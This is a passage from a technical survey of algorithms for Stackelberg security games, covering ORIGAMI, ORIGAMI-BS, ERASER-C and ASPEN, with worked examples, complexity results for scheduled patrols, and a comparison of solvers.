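ORIGAMI starts with no coverage at all, when the attacker's best payoff is the highest uncovered payoff in the game. It then lowers this level in steps:

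1. Sort the targets by their uncovered payoff to the attacker, highest first, and put the first one in the attack set.
2. Take the uncovered payoff of the next target as the new level, and calculate the coverage that brings every target in the attack set down to it.
3. If the defender has enough resources and every target stays below full coverage, adopt this coverage, add the next target to the attack set and return to step 2.
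4. Otherwise, or if no targets are left to add, lower the level as far as the resources and the limit of full coverage allow, and stop.

In the four-target example, the uncovered payoffs are 10, 8, 5 and 2, and every covered payoff is 0. The table shows the coverage needed at each level.

| Level | Target 1 | Target 2 | Target 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 8 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 |
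| 5 | 0.5 | 0.375 | 0 | 0.875 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.75 | 0.6 | 2.15 |

The defender has one resource, so she can reach level 5 but not level 2. At level 5 she has 0.125 of a resource left to divide among the first three targets. Lowering the value of target t by one unit takes 1/(Aᵘ(t) − Aᶜ(t)) of coverage, which is 0.1, 0.125 and 0.2 for these targets, or 0.425 in total. The remaining 0.125 lowers the level by 0.125/0.425 = 5/17, from 5 to 80/17. The final coverage is (9/17, 7/17, 1/17, 0), the same as the linear programs' solution.

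Gan, Elkind and Wooldridge (2018), in *Stackelberg Security Games with Multiple Uncoordinated Defenders*, compare this process to filling connected tanks with water. Each target is a tank, and coverage is the water. A tank's width is 1/(Aᵘ(t) − Aᶜ(t)), so every tank holds one unit when full. Tanks for more attractive targets have lower floors, so water reaches them first. The attacker's payoff falls as the surface rises. Because the tanks are connected, the surface is at the same height in every tank that contains water.

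### When a target reaches full coverage

The analogy of connected tanks fails once one of them is full. Suppose the attacker gets 6 from target 1 even when it is guarded, perhaps because even a failed attack there brings publicity. All other payoffs stay the same, and the defender now has two resources.

Lowering the level from 10 to 8 requires coverage of 2/4 = 0.5 at target 1. Lowering it to the next level, 5, would require coverage of 5/4 there, which is impossible because full coverage only lowers target 1's value to 6. The algorithm therefore stops at level 6, where target 1 needs full coverage and target 2 needs 2/8 = 0.25. The coverage vector is (1, 0.25, 0, 0), which leaves 0.75 of a resource unused.

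The defender could use the spare 0.75 on targets 3 and 4 without changing anything. Using it on target 2 would take that target out of the attack set, which would hurt her only if she preferred to be attacked there. Here she doesn't, because she gets 0 from an attack on target 1 and −6.75 from one on target 2. But suppose her payoff from an attack on target 1 were −8 with a guard present and −10 without one. She would then prefer an attack on target 2, and extra coverage there would drive the attacker to target 1 and lower her payoff from −6.75 to −8. ORIGAMI avoids this by keeping the attack set as large as possible.

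The final level is always the higher of two numbers: the level at which the resources run out and the highest covered payoff of any target. With two resources, the first number would be about 4.35 if coverage could exceed 1, so the final level is 6, the covered payoff of target 1. With one resource, the defender runs out at 20/3, or about 6.67, before target 1 reaches full coverage, and the coverage vector is (5/6, 1/6, 0, 0).

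Kiekintveld and colleagues describe both stopping rules correctly in their text, but their pseudocode contains errors. One test ends the loop when the next step needs no more than the remaining resources, but it should end the loop when the step needs more. Another test checks whether a variable is at least −∞, which is always true, so the loop ends on its first pass.

Even with these two tests corrected, the pseudocode can assign more coverage than the resources allow. If a step would take some target beyond full coverage, the pseudocode sets the level to that target's covered payoff, even when the resources run out before that level is reached. In the version with one resource, it would return (1, 0.25, 0, 0), which takes 1.25 resources. Using the higher of the covered payoff and the level at which the resources run out fixes this.

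### Why the coverage is optimal

Kiekintveld and colleagues proved that ORIGAMI's coverage vector is also an optimal solution of ERASER's integer program, which makes it part of a strong Stackelberg equilibrium. The proof shows that no defender commitment can lead the attacker to choose a target outside ORIGAMI's attack set, and that none can give the defender a higher payoff than ORIGAMI's coverage when the attacker chooses a target inside it.

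Let x* be ORIGAMI's final level. No commitment can hold the attacker's payoff below x* because, by the third observation, a lower level would require more resources than the defender has or coverage above 1 at some target.

Under any other commitment, the attacker chooses some target t and gets at least x* there. The uncovered payoff of t must therefore be at least x*, so t is also in ORIGAMI's attack set. The other commitment cannot cover t more than ORIGAMI does, because the extra coverage would push the attacker's payoff there below x*. Since coverage helps the defender, an attack on t gives her at least as much under ORIGAMI's plan as under the other commitment. The attacker breaks ties in her favour, so no other commitment can give her a higher equilibrium payoff than ORIGAMI's plan.

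ORIGAMI computes coverage without using the defender's payoffs. It gives every target in the attack set the highest coverage at which the attacker is still willing to strike it, so the same coverage vector is best whichever of these targets the defender prefers to have attacked. This is why the linear programs for targets 1, 2 and 3 all returned the same coverage. The defender's payoffs only determine which of the tied targets she prefers and her payoff when it is attacked.

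If the defender's loss from an unguarded attack on target 2 rose from 9 to 900, ORIGAMI would still cover that target with probability 7/17. This coverage is optimal because she can steer the attacker to target 1 by covering that target slightly less. If he attacked target 2 anyway, her expected payoff would be about −529.

ORIGAMI's coverage is both a minimax strategy and a Nash equilibrium strategy. It minimises the attacker's best payoff, which is different from maximising the defender's worst-case payoff. Korzhyk and colleagues illustrate this with one resource and three targets that the attacker values equally, but where the defender gains different amounts by catching him. Suppose she gets 1, 2 and 3 for catching him at targets 1, 2 and 3 respectively, and 0 if she misses him. ORIGAMI covers each target with probability 1/3, which gives her 1 if she steers the attack to target 3 but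 only 1/3 if it falls on target 1. Coverage of (6/11, 3/11, 2/11) guarantees her 6/11 wherever he attacks. This is safer if she cannot predict him, but she gives up almost half of what she could get from an attacker who responds as the model assumes.

### ORIGAMI-MILP

Kiekintveld and colleagues also expressed the same idea as a mixed-integer linear program, ORIGAMI-MILP. Let a be the attacker's best attainable payoff, and let g(t) be 1 if target t is in the attack set and 0 otherwise. The program is

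minimise a

subject to the following constraints for every target t:

1. 0 ≤ cₜ ≤ 1, and the total coverage Σₜ cₜ is at most m.
2. A(t, c) ≤ a. No target is worth more than a to the attacker.
3. a − A(t, c) ≤ (1 − g(t)) · M. A target in the attack set is worth exactly a.
4. cₜ ≤ g(t). Only targets in the attack set get any coverage.

ERASER selects the one target that the attacker strikes and maximises the defender's payoff there, whereas ORIGAMI-MILP selects the whole attack set without using the defender's payoffs. In the four-target example, ORIGAMI-MILP sets g to 1 for the first three targets and returns a = 80/17.

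The binary variables do not affect the minimum value of a. They only stop the program from shrinking the attack set by wasting coverage. With target 1's covered payoff at 6 and two resources, a program without them could return the coverage (1, 1, 0, 0), which also limits the attacker's payoff to 6. A user could therefore drop the binary variables and the last two constraints, find a with an ordinary linear program, and calculate the coverage from the formula.

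### Faster ways to find the level

Each step of ORIGAMI updates the coverage of every target already in the attack set, and there can be almost as many steps as targets. The running time is therefore O(n²). A game with 1,000 targets can take about 500,000 updates.

In a footnote, Kiekintveld and colleagues suggested replacing the steps with a binary search for the size of the attack set. Shi, Tang and colleagues (2018), in *Designing the Game to Play*, worked this out as an algorithm called ORIGAMI-BS. If the attack set consists of the first k targets in the sorted list, the level follows directly from the requirement that their coverage add up to m:

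x = (Σ wₜ · Aᵘ(t) − m) / Σ wₜ, where wₜ = 1/(Aᵘ(t) − Aᶜ(t))

Both sums run over the first k targets. If x is higher than the uncovered payoff of the last target in the set, that target would need negative coverage, so k is too large. If x is lower than the uncovered payoff of the next target outside the set, the attacker would prefer that target, so k is too small.

In the four-target example with one resource, k = 2 gives a level of 4.44, which is too low because target 3 is worth 5 without coverage. With k = 4 the level is 3.24, which is more than target 4 is worth. With k = 3 it is 4.71, which is correctly below the value of target 3 and above that of target 4. The search halves the range of possible sizes each time, so 1,000 targets take about ten trials. If any targets then have coverage above 1, the algorithm raises the level to the highest covered payoff among them. Including the sorting,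 the running time is O(n log n).

Lerma, Kreinovich and Kiekintveld (2011), in *Linear-Time Resource Allocation in Security Games with Identical Fully Protective Resources*, avoid sorting as well. Their fastest algorithm assumes that the attacker gets exactly 0 from any covered target, so that protection is complete from his point of view. The level for the first k targets then simplifies to

x = (k − m) / Σ (1/Aᵘ(t))

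They also assume that either no target has full coverage or there is only one resource. ORIGAMI's solution always meets the first condition when there are fewer resources than targets. Full coverage would reduce a target's value to 0, and the attacker's best payoff can be that low only if every target has full coverage.

The algorithm begins with all the targets undecided and repeats three steps:

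1. Find the median uncovered payoff among the undecided targets, and split them into an upper and a lower half.
2. Calculate the level that would result from covering the upper half together with any targets already marked for coverage.
3. If the level is below the highest payoff in the lower half, mark the upper half for coverage. If it is above the lowest payoff in the upper half, rule out the lower half. If neither is true, stop.

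In the example, the algorithm first takes targets 1 and 2 as the upper half, which gives a level of 4.44. This is below target 3's payoff of 5, so the algorithm marks targets 1 and 2 for coverage. It then splits targets 3 and 4, adds target 3 and gets 4.71, the correct level. Finding a median takes linear time, and each round leaves half as many undecided targets, so the total work is proportional to n + n/2 + n/4 + ..., which is less than 2n.

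For other covered payoffs, Lerma and colleagues give an O(n log n) method that sorts the covered and uncovered payoffs together and searches for the interval containing the level. If some target has full coverage, a final pass checks whether the defender would gain by reducing coverage elsewhere to bring another target back into the attack set.

Even the general case can be solved in linear time. The halving procedure also works with Shi and colleagues' weighted formula, and finds the level at which the resources run out. One more pass through the targets finds the highest covered payoff, and the answer is the higher of the two.

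### What happens when an assumption fails

Suppose a defender has one resource to protect two targets, and covering target 1 makes an attack there worse for her, perhaps because a gunfight would kill bystanders. The attacker gets 4 from target 1 and 2 from target 2 if they are uncovered, and 0 from either if it is covered. The defender loses 5 from an attack on target 1 if it is covered and 1 if it is not. She loses nothing from an attack on target 2 if it is covered and 10 if it is not.

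ORIGAMI uses only the attacker's payoffs and returns the coverage (2/3, 1/3). The attacker chooses target 1, and the defender gets −3.67. If the defender instead leaves target 1 open and always guards target 2, the attacker still chooses target 1, but the defender gets −1. ERASER can find this better plan because it maximises the defender's payoff directly. The other half of the assumption is also needed, because the coverage formula divides by zero if coverage makes no difference to the attacker at some target.

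The defender may also be unable to set each target's coverage separately. Suppose that in the four-target example her one resource covers either targets 1 and 2 or targets 3 and 4. Targets 1 and 2 then always have the same coverage, so target 1 remains more attractive than target 2 unless both are fully covered. She minimises the attacker's best expected payoff by covering the first pair two thirds of the time. The attacker then expects 3.33 from either target 1 or target 3, but 2.67 from target 2. Lerma and colleagues warn that when resources have constraints or cover several targets, minimising the attacker's payoff and maximising the attack set no longer guarantee an equilibrium.

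With several attacker types, there is no single attacker payoff level to lower. In the two-target game used to explain DOBSS, type A is indifferent between the targets when target 1's coverage is 0.8, and type B when it is 0.2, so no coverage vector makes both indifferent. The optimal coverage of target 1 is 0.8 because type A appears 70 per cent of the time, but it would be 0.2 if the two types' probabilities were reversed. The optimum therefore depends on these probabilities as well as the attackers' payoffs. Li, Conitzer and Korzhyk note in *Catcher-Evader Games* that many techniques for compact security games do not extend to several types.

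Equalising also fails when the attacker can strike more than one target. In a game with three targets and one resource, an uncovered attack gains the attacker 10 at target 1 and 1 at each of the others. It costs the defender 1 at target 1 and 10 at each of the others. A covered attack gives both sides 0. ORIGAMI's coverage of (19/21, 1/21, 1/21) works very well against a single attack, because the defender can steer the attacker to target 1, where her expected loss is only 0.1.

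If the attacker strikes two targets, however, at least one of them must be target 2 or target 3, and the defender's expected loss is at least 9.62. She would do better to leave target 1 open and cover each of the other two half the time. The attacker would then strike target 1 and one of the others, and her expected loss would be 6.

*Security Games with Multiple Attacker Resources* gives a polynomial-time algorithm for finding Nash equilibria. The algorithm gradually increases the defender's resources and maintains an equilibrium throughout, much as ORIGAMI keeps the attacker indifferent. But when the attacker can attack several targets, the defender's Nash equilibrium strategy can differ from the optimal commitment. *Additive Security Games* (Clanin and Bhattacharya, 2022) classifies these Nash equilibria into seven types and derives formulas for each. It assumes that a player's total payoff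 is the sum of the payoffs from the attacked targets. Without this assumption, finding an equilibrium is NP-hard in general.

### Later algorithms that use the same idea

ORIGAMI is fast enough to use as a subroutine in algorithms for harder problems. Clanin and Bhattacharya note that ASPEN, an algorithm for resources that follow schedules, uses ORIGAMI to guide its search. Shi and colleagues use it in games where the defender can change the attacker's payoffs as well as her coverage. For example, a wildlife agency might set higher fines for poaching in some areas than in others.

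If the defender can change each payoff within a fixed range, she considers each target in turn. She assumes the attacker will choose it, makes it as attractive to the attacker as allowed and every other target as unattractive as allowed, and runs ORIGAMI-BS. She then keeps the best result. This takes n runs and O(n² log n) time in total.

Suppose the defender in the four-target example can raise or lower the attacker's uncovered payoff at each target by up to 1. To draw the attack to target 1, she changes these payoffs from 10, 8, 5 and 2 to 11, 7, 4 and 1. The optimal coverage becomes (11/18, 7/18, 0, 0), and her expected payoff rises from −2.82 to −2.33. Drawing the attack to target 2 or 3 gives her less, and she cannot draw it to target 4. Her own payoffs now affect the plan because they determine which target she should make more attractive.

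The problem is harder when all the changes share one budget. Shi and colleagues solve it by branch and bound, using ORIGAMI-BS to compute bounds quickly. Spending the whole budget on the target where the defender wants the attack gives a lower bound, since she can certainly achieve that payoff. Assuming she could spend the whole budget separately on every target gives an upper bound. The method solved games with up to 250 targets in a few minutes, to within a chosen error.

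Gan and colleagues extended the tank-filling idea to several defenders who protect the same targets but value them differently, such as countries that patrol the same waters. Their procedure starts with a trial level for the attacker's payoff, and the defenders allocate their resources in turn. Each covers the targets where an attack would hurt her most, until the attacker's payoff at those targets falls to the trial level or her resources run out. The procedure then lowers the level if resources are left over and raises it if there is a shortage.

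Ties are harder to handle with several defenders than with one, because the defenders may disagree about which tied target they would rather see attacked. Gan and colleagues therefore assume that each defender expects the attacker to break ties in the way that is worst for her. Under this assumption, an exact equilibrium may not exist, and deciding whether one does is NP-hard. But there is always an approximate equilibrium, in which no defender can gain more than an arbitrarily small amount by changing her plan, and their method finds one in polynomial time.

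Mutzari, Aumann and Kraus (2022), in *Robust Solutions for Multi-Defender Stackelberg Security Games*, object that such solutions depend on exact ties, which a slight error in the attacker's payoffs would break. In their model, the probability of an attack on each target changes smoothly with the targets' values, and clearly inferior targets are very unlikely to be attacked. A small error then changes the defenders' payoffs only slightly, and approximate equilibria still exist.

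These methods all let a defender choose each target's coverage separately. Song, Ling and Fang (2023), in *Multi-defender Security Games with Schedules*, showed that an equilibrium may not exist when several defenders' resources must cover fixed groups of targets, called schedules. For two defenders, they showed that an equilibrium exists and can be computed in polynomial time if each defender may provide less coverage than her schedules allow.

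## Resources that must follow schedules: ERASER-C and ASPEN

An air marshal who flies from New York to London also has to fly back, so protecting one flight commits the marshal to others. ERASER and ORIGAMI cannot represent this because they let the defender set each target's coverage separately. They might cover a valuable outbound flight half the time but never cover its less valuable return flight, which no marshal could do. Kiekintveld and colleagues point out that the flights a marshal can take depend on the marshal's current location, flight times and connections.

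In their example, one resource can cover either targets 1 and 2 together or targets 2 and 3 together. ERASER would accept the coverage vector (0.5, 0, 0.5), since it adds up to one resource. But the resource also covers target 2 whenever it covers target 1 or target 3, so the real coverage is (0.5, 1, 0.5).

### Adding schedules to ERASER

ERASER-C, where C stands for "constrained", extends ERASER by assigning resources to schedules instead of single targets and by allowing several *resource types*, each with its own list of schedules. For example, a marshal based in Chicago can fly different round trips than a marshal based in Miami can.

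Let h(s, k) be the probability that a resource of type k follows schedule s, and let x(s) be the probability that any resource does. If mₖ is the number of resources of type k, the new constraints are as follows:

1. x(s) = Σₖ h(s, k) ≤ 1 for every schedule s.
2. cₜ is the sum of x(s) over all schedules that contain target t, and it is at most 1.
3. Σₛ h(s, k) ≤ mₖ for every type k.
4. h(s, k) = 0 if type k cannot follow schedule s.

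The rest of the program is the same as in ERASER, and it still does not list assignments. With 200 flights, 600 round trips and three types of marshal, it has 1,800 h variables, however many marshals there are.

The program returns probabilities for schedules, and the defender still has to find assignments that produce them. Kiekintveld and colleagues acknowledged that this can be impossible if schedules can take any form. For air marshals, they relied on every schedule containing exactly two flights and on the schedules forming no odd cycles. An odd cycle is a closed chain of an odd number of flights in which each neighbouring pair is a schedule.

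Round trips meet both restrictions. If each flight is a point and each schedule is a line between two points, every line joins an outbound flight to a return flight. A network whose points split into two groups, with every line running from one group to the other, is called *bipartite* and cannot contain an odd cycle.

### Coverage that no assignment can produce

Korzhyk and colleagues showed that these restrictions are not enough when resources differ. In their counterexample, two marshals protect outbound flights 1 and 2 and return flights 3 and 4. The first marshal can fly either flights 1 and 3 or flights 2 and 4. The second can fly either flights 1 and 4 or flights 2 and 3.

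If each marshal chooses each of the two round trips half the time, every flight gets 0.5 coverage from the first marshal and 0.5 from the second. The program adds these to get a coverage of 1, which would mean that every flight is always protected. But whichever trips the marshals choose, they are both on one flight and leave another unprotected.

| First marshal | Second marshal | Flight with both marshals | Flight with none |
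|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 3 | 1 and 4 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 and 3 | 2 and 3 | 3 | 4 |
| 2 and 4 | 1 and 4 | 4 | 3 |
| 2 and 4 | 2 and 3 | 2 | 1 |

The marshals can cover at most three flights at once, so the highest coverage they can give every flight equally is 3/4, which they achieve by using the four combinations equally often. If the defender loses 8 when an unprotected flight is attacked and nothing when an attack is foiled, the program predicts a loss of 0, but her true expected loss is 2.

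Identical marshals would not have this problem, because one could fly 1 and 3 while the other flew 2 and 4. More generally, when marshals are identical and every schedule is a round trip, the schedule probabilities form a table with a row for each outbound flight and a column for each return. Korzhyk and colleagues report that an adaptation of the Birkhoff–von Neumann theorem then solves the problem. When marshals differ, the table needs a third dimension for the marshal, and the theorem does not extend to three dimensions.

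Two further counterexamples show that the computed coverage can also be impossible to achieve when resources are identical. In one, three resources protect six targets, and each schedule covers either two of targets 1, 2 and 3 or two of targets 4, 5 and 6. Using each of the six possible pairs half the time would add up to full coverage of every target. But the three resources can cover at most five targets at once, because covering all of one group takes two resources and the third can cover only two targets in the other.

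The other counterexample has two resources and four schedules of three targets each, which can be written as {1, 2, 3}, {1, 4, 5}, {2, 4, 6} and {3, 5, 6}. Any two of these schedules share a target, so two resources cover at most five of the six targets at once. Full coverage is therefore impossible, even though each target is in two schedules and using every schedule half the time again seems to provide it. In both games, the highest coverage probability that all targets can share is 5/6.

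These errors all make the defender look safer than she is. Every mixed strategy that sends at most one resource to each target satisfies ERASER-C's constraints, but so do some probabilities that no strategy can produce. The program's optimum is therefore an upper bound on what such strategies can achieve. Kiekintveld and colleagues found that, on realistic flight data, even simple heuristics produced assignments that closely matched the computed coverage. This suggests the gap may often be small for round trips, although they gave no figures for it.

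### When the problem is hard

A better compact program cannot fix all these failures unless P = NP. Korzhyk and colleagues classified the games by schedule length and by whether the resources are identical, assuming that a resource can also cover any part of a schedule.

| Resources | Single targets | Pairs, bipartite | Pairs in general | Three or more targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical | polynomial | polynomial | polynomial | NP-hard |
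| Different | polynomial | NP-hard | NP-hard | NP-hard |

All the hardness results hold even in zero-sum games. The case that motivated ERASER-C, with round trips and several types of marshal, is therefore NP-hard. Korzhyk and colleagues proved this by reduction from satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values makes a logical formula true.

The result for pairs with identical resources is more surprising, because the problem can be solved in polynomial time even though the coverage program can give a wrong answer, as the two triangles showed. The proof uses the baseline method's linear programs, which have too many variables to list. But the dual of the program for an attacked target t* has only n + 1 variables, where n is the number of targets, and one constraint for each assignment.

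The *ellipsoid method*, a general algorithm for linear programs, can solve the dual in polynomial time without listing its constraints. It only needs a fast way to find a constraint that a proposed solution violates. Let yₜ be the dual variable for the constraint that stops the attacker from preferring target t to t*. The proposed solution then gives each target a weight:

w(t) = yₜ · (Aᵘ(t) − Aᶜ(t)) for every target t other than t*

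w(t*) = Dᶜ(t*) − Dᵘ(t*) − (Aᵘ(t*) − Aᶜ(t*)) · Σ yₜ, where the sum leaves out t*

Covering a target other than t* is useful because it deters an attack there. Covering t* reduces the damage from the expected attack but also makes t* less attractive to the attacker, so its weight can be negative. The paper's formula for w(t*) omits the defender's gain, Dᶜ(t*) − Dᵘ(t*), but the proof still works because it only requires each target to have a fixed weight.

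The most violated constraint belongs to the assignment whose covered targets have the highest total weight. When resources are identical and each schedule covers a pair of targets, finding that assignment means choosing at most m pairs that cover the most weight. This resembles the *matching* problem of pairing up points in a network, and a modified matching algorithm solves it in polynomial time.

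Taking the heaviest pair first would not always maximize the total weight covered. Suppose four targets have weights 3, 5, 5 and 3, and the possible pairs are {1, 2}, {2, 3} and {3, 4}. With two resources, starting with {2, 3} covers 13, while choosing {1, 2} and {3, 4} covers 16.

With three targets per schedule, the problem becomes as hard as *exact 3-cover*, the problem of deciding whether some triples from a given list together contain every element of a set exactly once. Exact 3-cover becomes a security game when each element is a target, each triple is a schedule, and the defender has one resource for every three elements. She gets 1 if the attacked target is covered and 0 otherwise, and the attacker's payoffs are the reverse.

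The defender can secure a payoff of 1 only if every target is covered with probability 1. Every assignment she uses must then cover all the targets, and she has just enough resources to do this if no two schedules overlap. Such an assignment exists exactly when the original problem has a solution. The counterexample with four triples has no solution, so the defender can secure only 5/6, although the coverage program gives a value of 1.

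### ASPEN: adding assignments as they are needed

ASPEN (Accelerated SPARS Engine) avoids impossible coverage by working with real assignments. Jain, Kardes and colleagues developed it in *Security Games with Arbitrary Schedules* (2010) for security problems with arbitrary schedules (SPARS). ERASER-C was in use for international flights, where a schedule is one departure and one return, but marshals on domestic flights often make longer tours through several cities.

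The difficulty is again the number of possible assignments. Jain and colleagues calculate that with 100 flights and tours of three flights, there are up to 100,000 schedules and about 2.8 × 10⁴³ ways to assign ten marshals to them. ASPEN uses *branch and price*, which combines branch and bound with column generation, so it stores only a small fraction of these assignments.

For each attacked target it examines, ASPEN alternates between two problems:

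1. The *master program* is the baseline linear program for that target, restricted to the assignments found so far. It finds the best probabilities for them.
2. The dual variables of the master program give each target a weight, as in the matching argument.
3. A *subproblem* searches all feasible assignments for the one whose targets have the highest total weight.
4. If that assignment would improve the defender's payoff, ASPEN adds it to the master program and returns to step 1. Otherwise the solution is optimal over all assignments, including those it never generated.

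A five-flight game from Jain and colleagues shows the process. The schedules are the pairs {1, 2}, {2, 3}, {3, 4}, {4, 5} and {1, 5}, which form a ring. Each of the three marshals must fly both flights of a pair, and no flight may carry more than one marshal. So at most two marshals can work at once, which leaves one flight uncovered. On every flight, a foiled attack gives the defender 1 and the attacker −1, and a successful attack gives the defender −5 and the attacker 5.

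Suppose ASPEN is solving the program for an attack on flight 5 and starts with only the assignment that leaves flight 5 open. The attack is certain to succeed, and the defender gets −5. Only covering flight 5 can improve this payoff, so ASPEN adds an assignment that covers flight 5 but leaves flight 4 open. Using each assignment half the time raises the defender's payoff to −2.

Covering flight 5 more often would now send the attacker to flight 4, so the two flights each have a weight of 3. Each existing assignment covers one of them, for a total weight of 3, but an assignment that leaves flight 3 uncovered covers both, for a total of 6. ASPEN adds that assignment and repeats the process.

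| Flights left open by the assignments so far | Coverage of flight 5 | Defender's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | −5 |
| 5, 4 | 1/2 | −2 |
| 5, 4, 3 | 2/3 | −1 |
| 5, 4, 3, 2 | 3/4 | −0.5 |
| 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 | 4/5 | −0.2 |

At the end, each flight has a weight of 1.2. An assignment can cover at most four flights, for a total weight of 4.8. The existing assignments already reach this total, so ASPEN stops. Each flight has coverage of 0.8, and the defender's payoff is −0.2. ERASER-C returns full coverage and a payoff of 1 because it can use each of the five pairs half the time. This result depends on the rules about sharing and splitting, since three marshals could cover all five flights if two of them could travel together on one flight.

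### Finding the next assignment with a network

To find the best new assignment, ASPEN represents schedules as paths in a network. Each resource type has a *source* that supplies one unit of flow for each resource of that type. Each schedule is a path from a source to a common *sink*, with one link for every target on the schedule. Sending one unit along a path means assigning one resource to that schedule. An extra path with no targets carries the units for idle resources.

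Each link has a cost equal to minus the weight of its target, so the minimum-cost flow gives the assignment with the highest total weight. A target can appear on many paths, but a further constraint limits the total flow through its links to one unit. In the five-flight game, the assignment that leaves flight 4 open sends one unit through flights 2 and 3, one through flights 1 and 5, and one along the extra path.

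Flow must be in whole units. Standard network flow problems with whole-number capacities always have an optimal solution in whole units, but the limits on shared targets remove this guarantee. Sending half a unit along each of the five paths would satisfy every limit but reproduce ERASER-C's impossible coverage. The subproblem can therefore be hard in the worst case, consistent with the hardness results.

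### Choosing which attacks to examine

ASPEN could run this process for every target and keep the best result, as the baseline method does. To save time, it first solves a relaxed game with an integer program called ORIGAMI-S. Like ORIGAMI-MILP, this program minimises the attacker's best payoff, but it replaces the detailed schedules with looser limits. The main ones are as follows:

- For each resource type, the program selects one target from every schedule. The coverage that the schedules give these selected targets adds up to at most the number of resources of that type, because a resource follows only one schedule.
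- Total coverage is at most the number of resources multiplied by the length of the longest schedule.

Every real strategy satisfies these limits, so the relaxed game gives an upper bound on the defender's payoff for each attacked target. Targets outside the relaxed game's attack set cannot be best responses in the real game either. ASPEN examines the remaining targets in descending order of their upper bounds and stops when its best solution is at least as good as the next bound.

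In the earlier four-target example, one resource covers either targets 1 and 2 or targets 3 and 4. If ORIGAMI-S selects targets 1 and 3, their combined coverage is at most 1. The relaxed solution is (2/3, 7/12, 1/3, 0), which gives upper bounds of −2, −3.75 and −2.67 for attacks on targets 1, 2 and 3. ASPEN then solves the real program for target 1 and gets exactly −2 by covering targets 1 and 2 two thirds of the time. No other target can give a higher value, so ASPEN stops after one program instead of four.

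The result depends on which targets ORIGAMI-S selects. If it selects targets 2 and 4, the relaxed game allows the coverage that two unrestricted resources could provide, and the bounds for targets 1 and 3 rise to −1.41 and −1.88. ASPEN then has to solve the programs for both of those targets. In the five-flight game, the relaxation allows full coverage and gives a bound of 1 for every flight. This bound is far above the true optimum of −0.2, so ASPEN has to solve all five programs.

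### Instance sizes and run times

Jain and colleagues first tested ASPEN on random games with round trips, the kind of schedule ERASER-C was designed for. They compared it with ERASER-C and with standard branch and price, which takes its bounds from the ordinary linear relaxation. They used 15 games for each setting and stopped runs after 30 minutes. ERASER-C returns only coverage, so they added a column generation step to find assignments that matched that coverage as closely as possible, and included this step in ERASER-C's run time.

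ASPEN was the fastest of the three, and in some cases six times faster than ERASER-C. Jain and colleagues had not expected this, since ASPEN solves a more general problem. They attribute the difference in speed to the number of assignments each method generated. The table shows the averages for games with 200 targets and 600 schedules.

| Resources | ASPEN | ERASER-C | Standard branch and price |
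|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 126 | 204 | 1,532 |
| 30 | 263 | 314 | 1,976 |
| 50 | 327 | 426 | 1,393 |

The figures for standard branch and price include only the assignments it generated before the time limit. They are still much higher than ASPEN's, which shows how much the ORIGAMI-S bounds help ASPEN.

The second set of tests used schedules of two to five targets, which ERASER-C cannot handle correctly. With 1,000 schedules and ten resources, there are up to 2.6 × 10²³ possible assignments. ASPEN solved games with 200 targets, 1,000 schedules and up to 20 resources in less than 8,000 seconds (a little over two hours) on average. With ten resources and up to 2,000 schedules, average times stayed below 25,000 seconds (about seven hours).

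Run time depended mainly on how many assignments ASPEN had to generate. With 1,000 schedules and ten resources, it generated 510 assignments on average when schedules had three targets and 941 when they had five. With five targets per schedule, doubling the resources to 20 raised the average only to 1,124 and hardly changed the run time.

Jain and colleagues could not compare ASPEN with another correct method on these larger games, because neither DOBSS nor standard branch and price could solve them. The games were also randomly generated, so they do not show how ASPEN would perform on a real airline's flight network. With 200 targets, they were still far smaller than the daily schedule of US airlines.

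### Patrol teams, road networks and repeated attacks

Later researchers extended these methods to games in which resources work together, attackers choose routes, or an attack has several stages.

Patrols can protect a target more effectively when several act there together. *Efficiently Solving Joint Activity Based Security Games* (Shieh, Jain and colleagues, 2013) presents two branch-and-price algorithms, SMARTO and SMARTH, for patrols that must coordinate their timing. The algorithms get their upper bounds from games that keep only the key scheduling constraints.

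**Road networks.** When police place checkpoints on streets and an attacker chooses a route to a target, both sides have too many choices to list. In *Security Scheduling for Real-world Networks*, Jain, Conitzer and Tambe describe SNARES, an algorithm that avoids listing them all by generating strategies for both sides as needed. It solved zero-sum games on the whole road network of Mumbai, which has 9,503 intersections and 20,416 streets. The slowest reported setting, with five checkpoints and eight targets, took about two hours.

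An attacker who strikes several targets in sequence can wait to see how the defender moves before striking again. *Facing Multiple Attacks in Adversarial Patrolling Games with Alarmed Targets* (2018) proves that he can sometimes gain strictly more by attacking in sequence than by attacking several targets at once. In *Tackling Sequential Attacks in Security Games*, Nguyen, Yadav and colleagues (2019) let the defender reassign her resources after each attack. They compute an equilibrium using compact descriptions of the game's history and the players' strategies.

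In *Defending a City from Multi-Drone Attacks* (2025), Mutzari, Deb and colleagues divide a city into neighbourhoods, solve a game between one attacking and one defending drone in each, and allocate the defender's drones among the neighbourhoods. In tests on maps of 80 cities with randomly assigned target values, the defender's expected loss was on average 2.84 times as high under a simple greedy defence as under their method. Their method took up to 3.5 hours on the largest map. Their proof that the plan is close to optimal requires well-separated neighbourhoods and other conditions that real cities do not always meet.

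## Speed, assumptions and use in the field compared

The faster solvers generally handle fewer types of games. The table gives the largest instance that researchers reported for each solver. The times come from different computers and years, so they are only a rough guide to speed.

| Solver | Input | Attacker types | Schedules | Payoff restriction | Computation | Largest instance reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
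| Multiple LPs | full payoff table | several, after the Harsanyi transformation | any, if listed | none | one linear program per attack | 784 assignments, 2 types: under 20 min |
| DOBSS | full payoff table | several | any, if listed | none | one integer program | 784 assignments, 4 types: under 80 s |
| HBGS | full payoff table | several | any, if listed | none | tree search with linear programs | 5 strategies per player, 50 types: 55 min |
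| HUNTER | full payoff table | several | any, if listed | none | best-first search with Benders decomposition | 5 strategies per player, 200 types: 19 min |
| ERASER | four payoffs per target | one in 2009, several later | none | none | one integer program | 3,000 targets, 25 resources: 13.3 min |
| ORIGAMI | four payoffs per target | one | none | coverage helps the defender and hurts the attacker | sorting and arithmetic | 1,000,000 targets, 10,000 resources: 1.51 h |
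| ERASER-C | four payoffs per target, plus schedules | one in 2009, several later | round trips; coverage may be impossible to implement | none | one integer program | 2,571 flights, 500 marshals: under 15 min |
| ASPEN | four payoffs per target, plus schedules | one | any | same as ORIGAMI, for its bounds | branch and price | 200 targets, 1,000 schedules, 20 resources: under 8,000 s |

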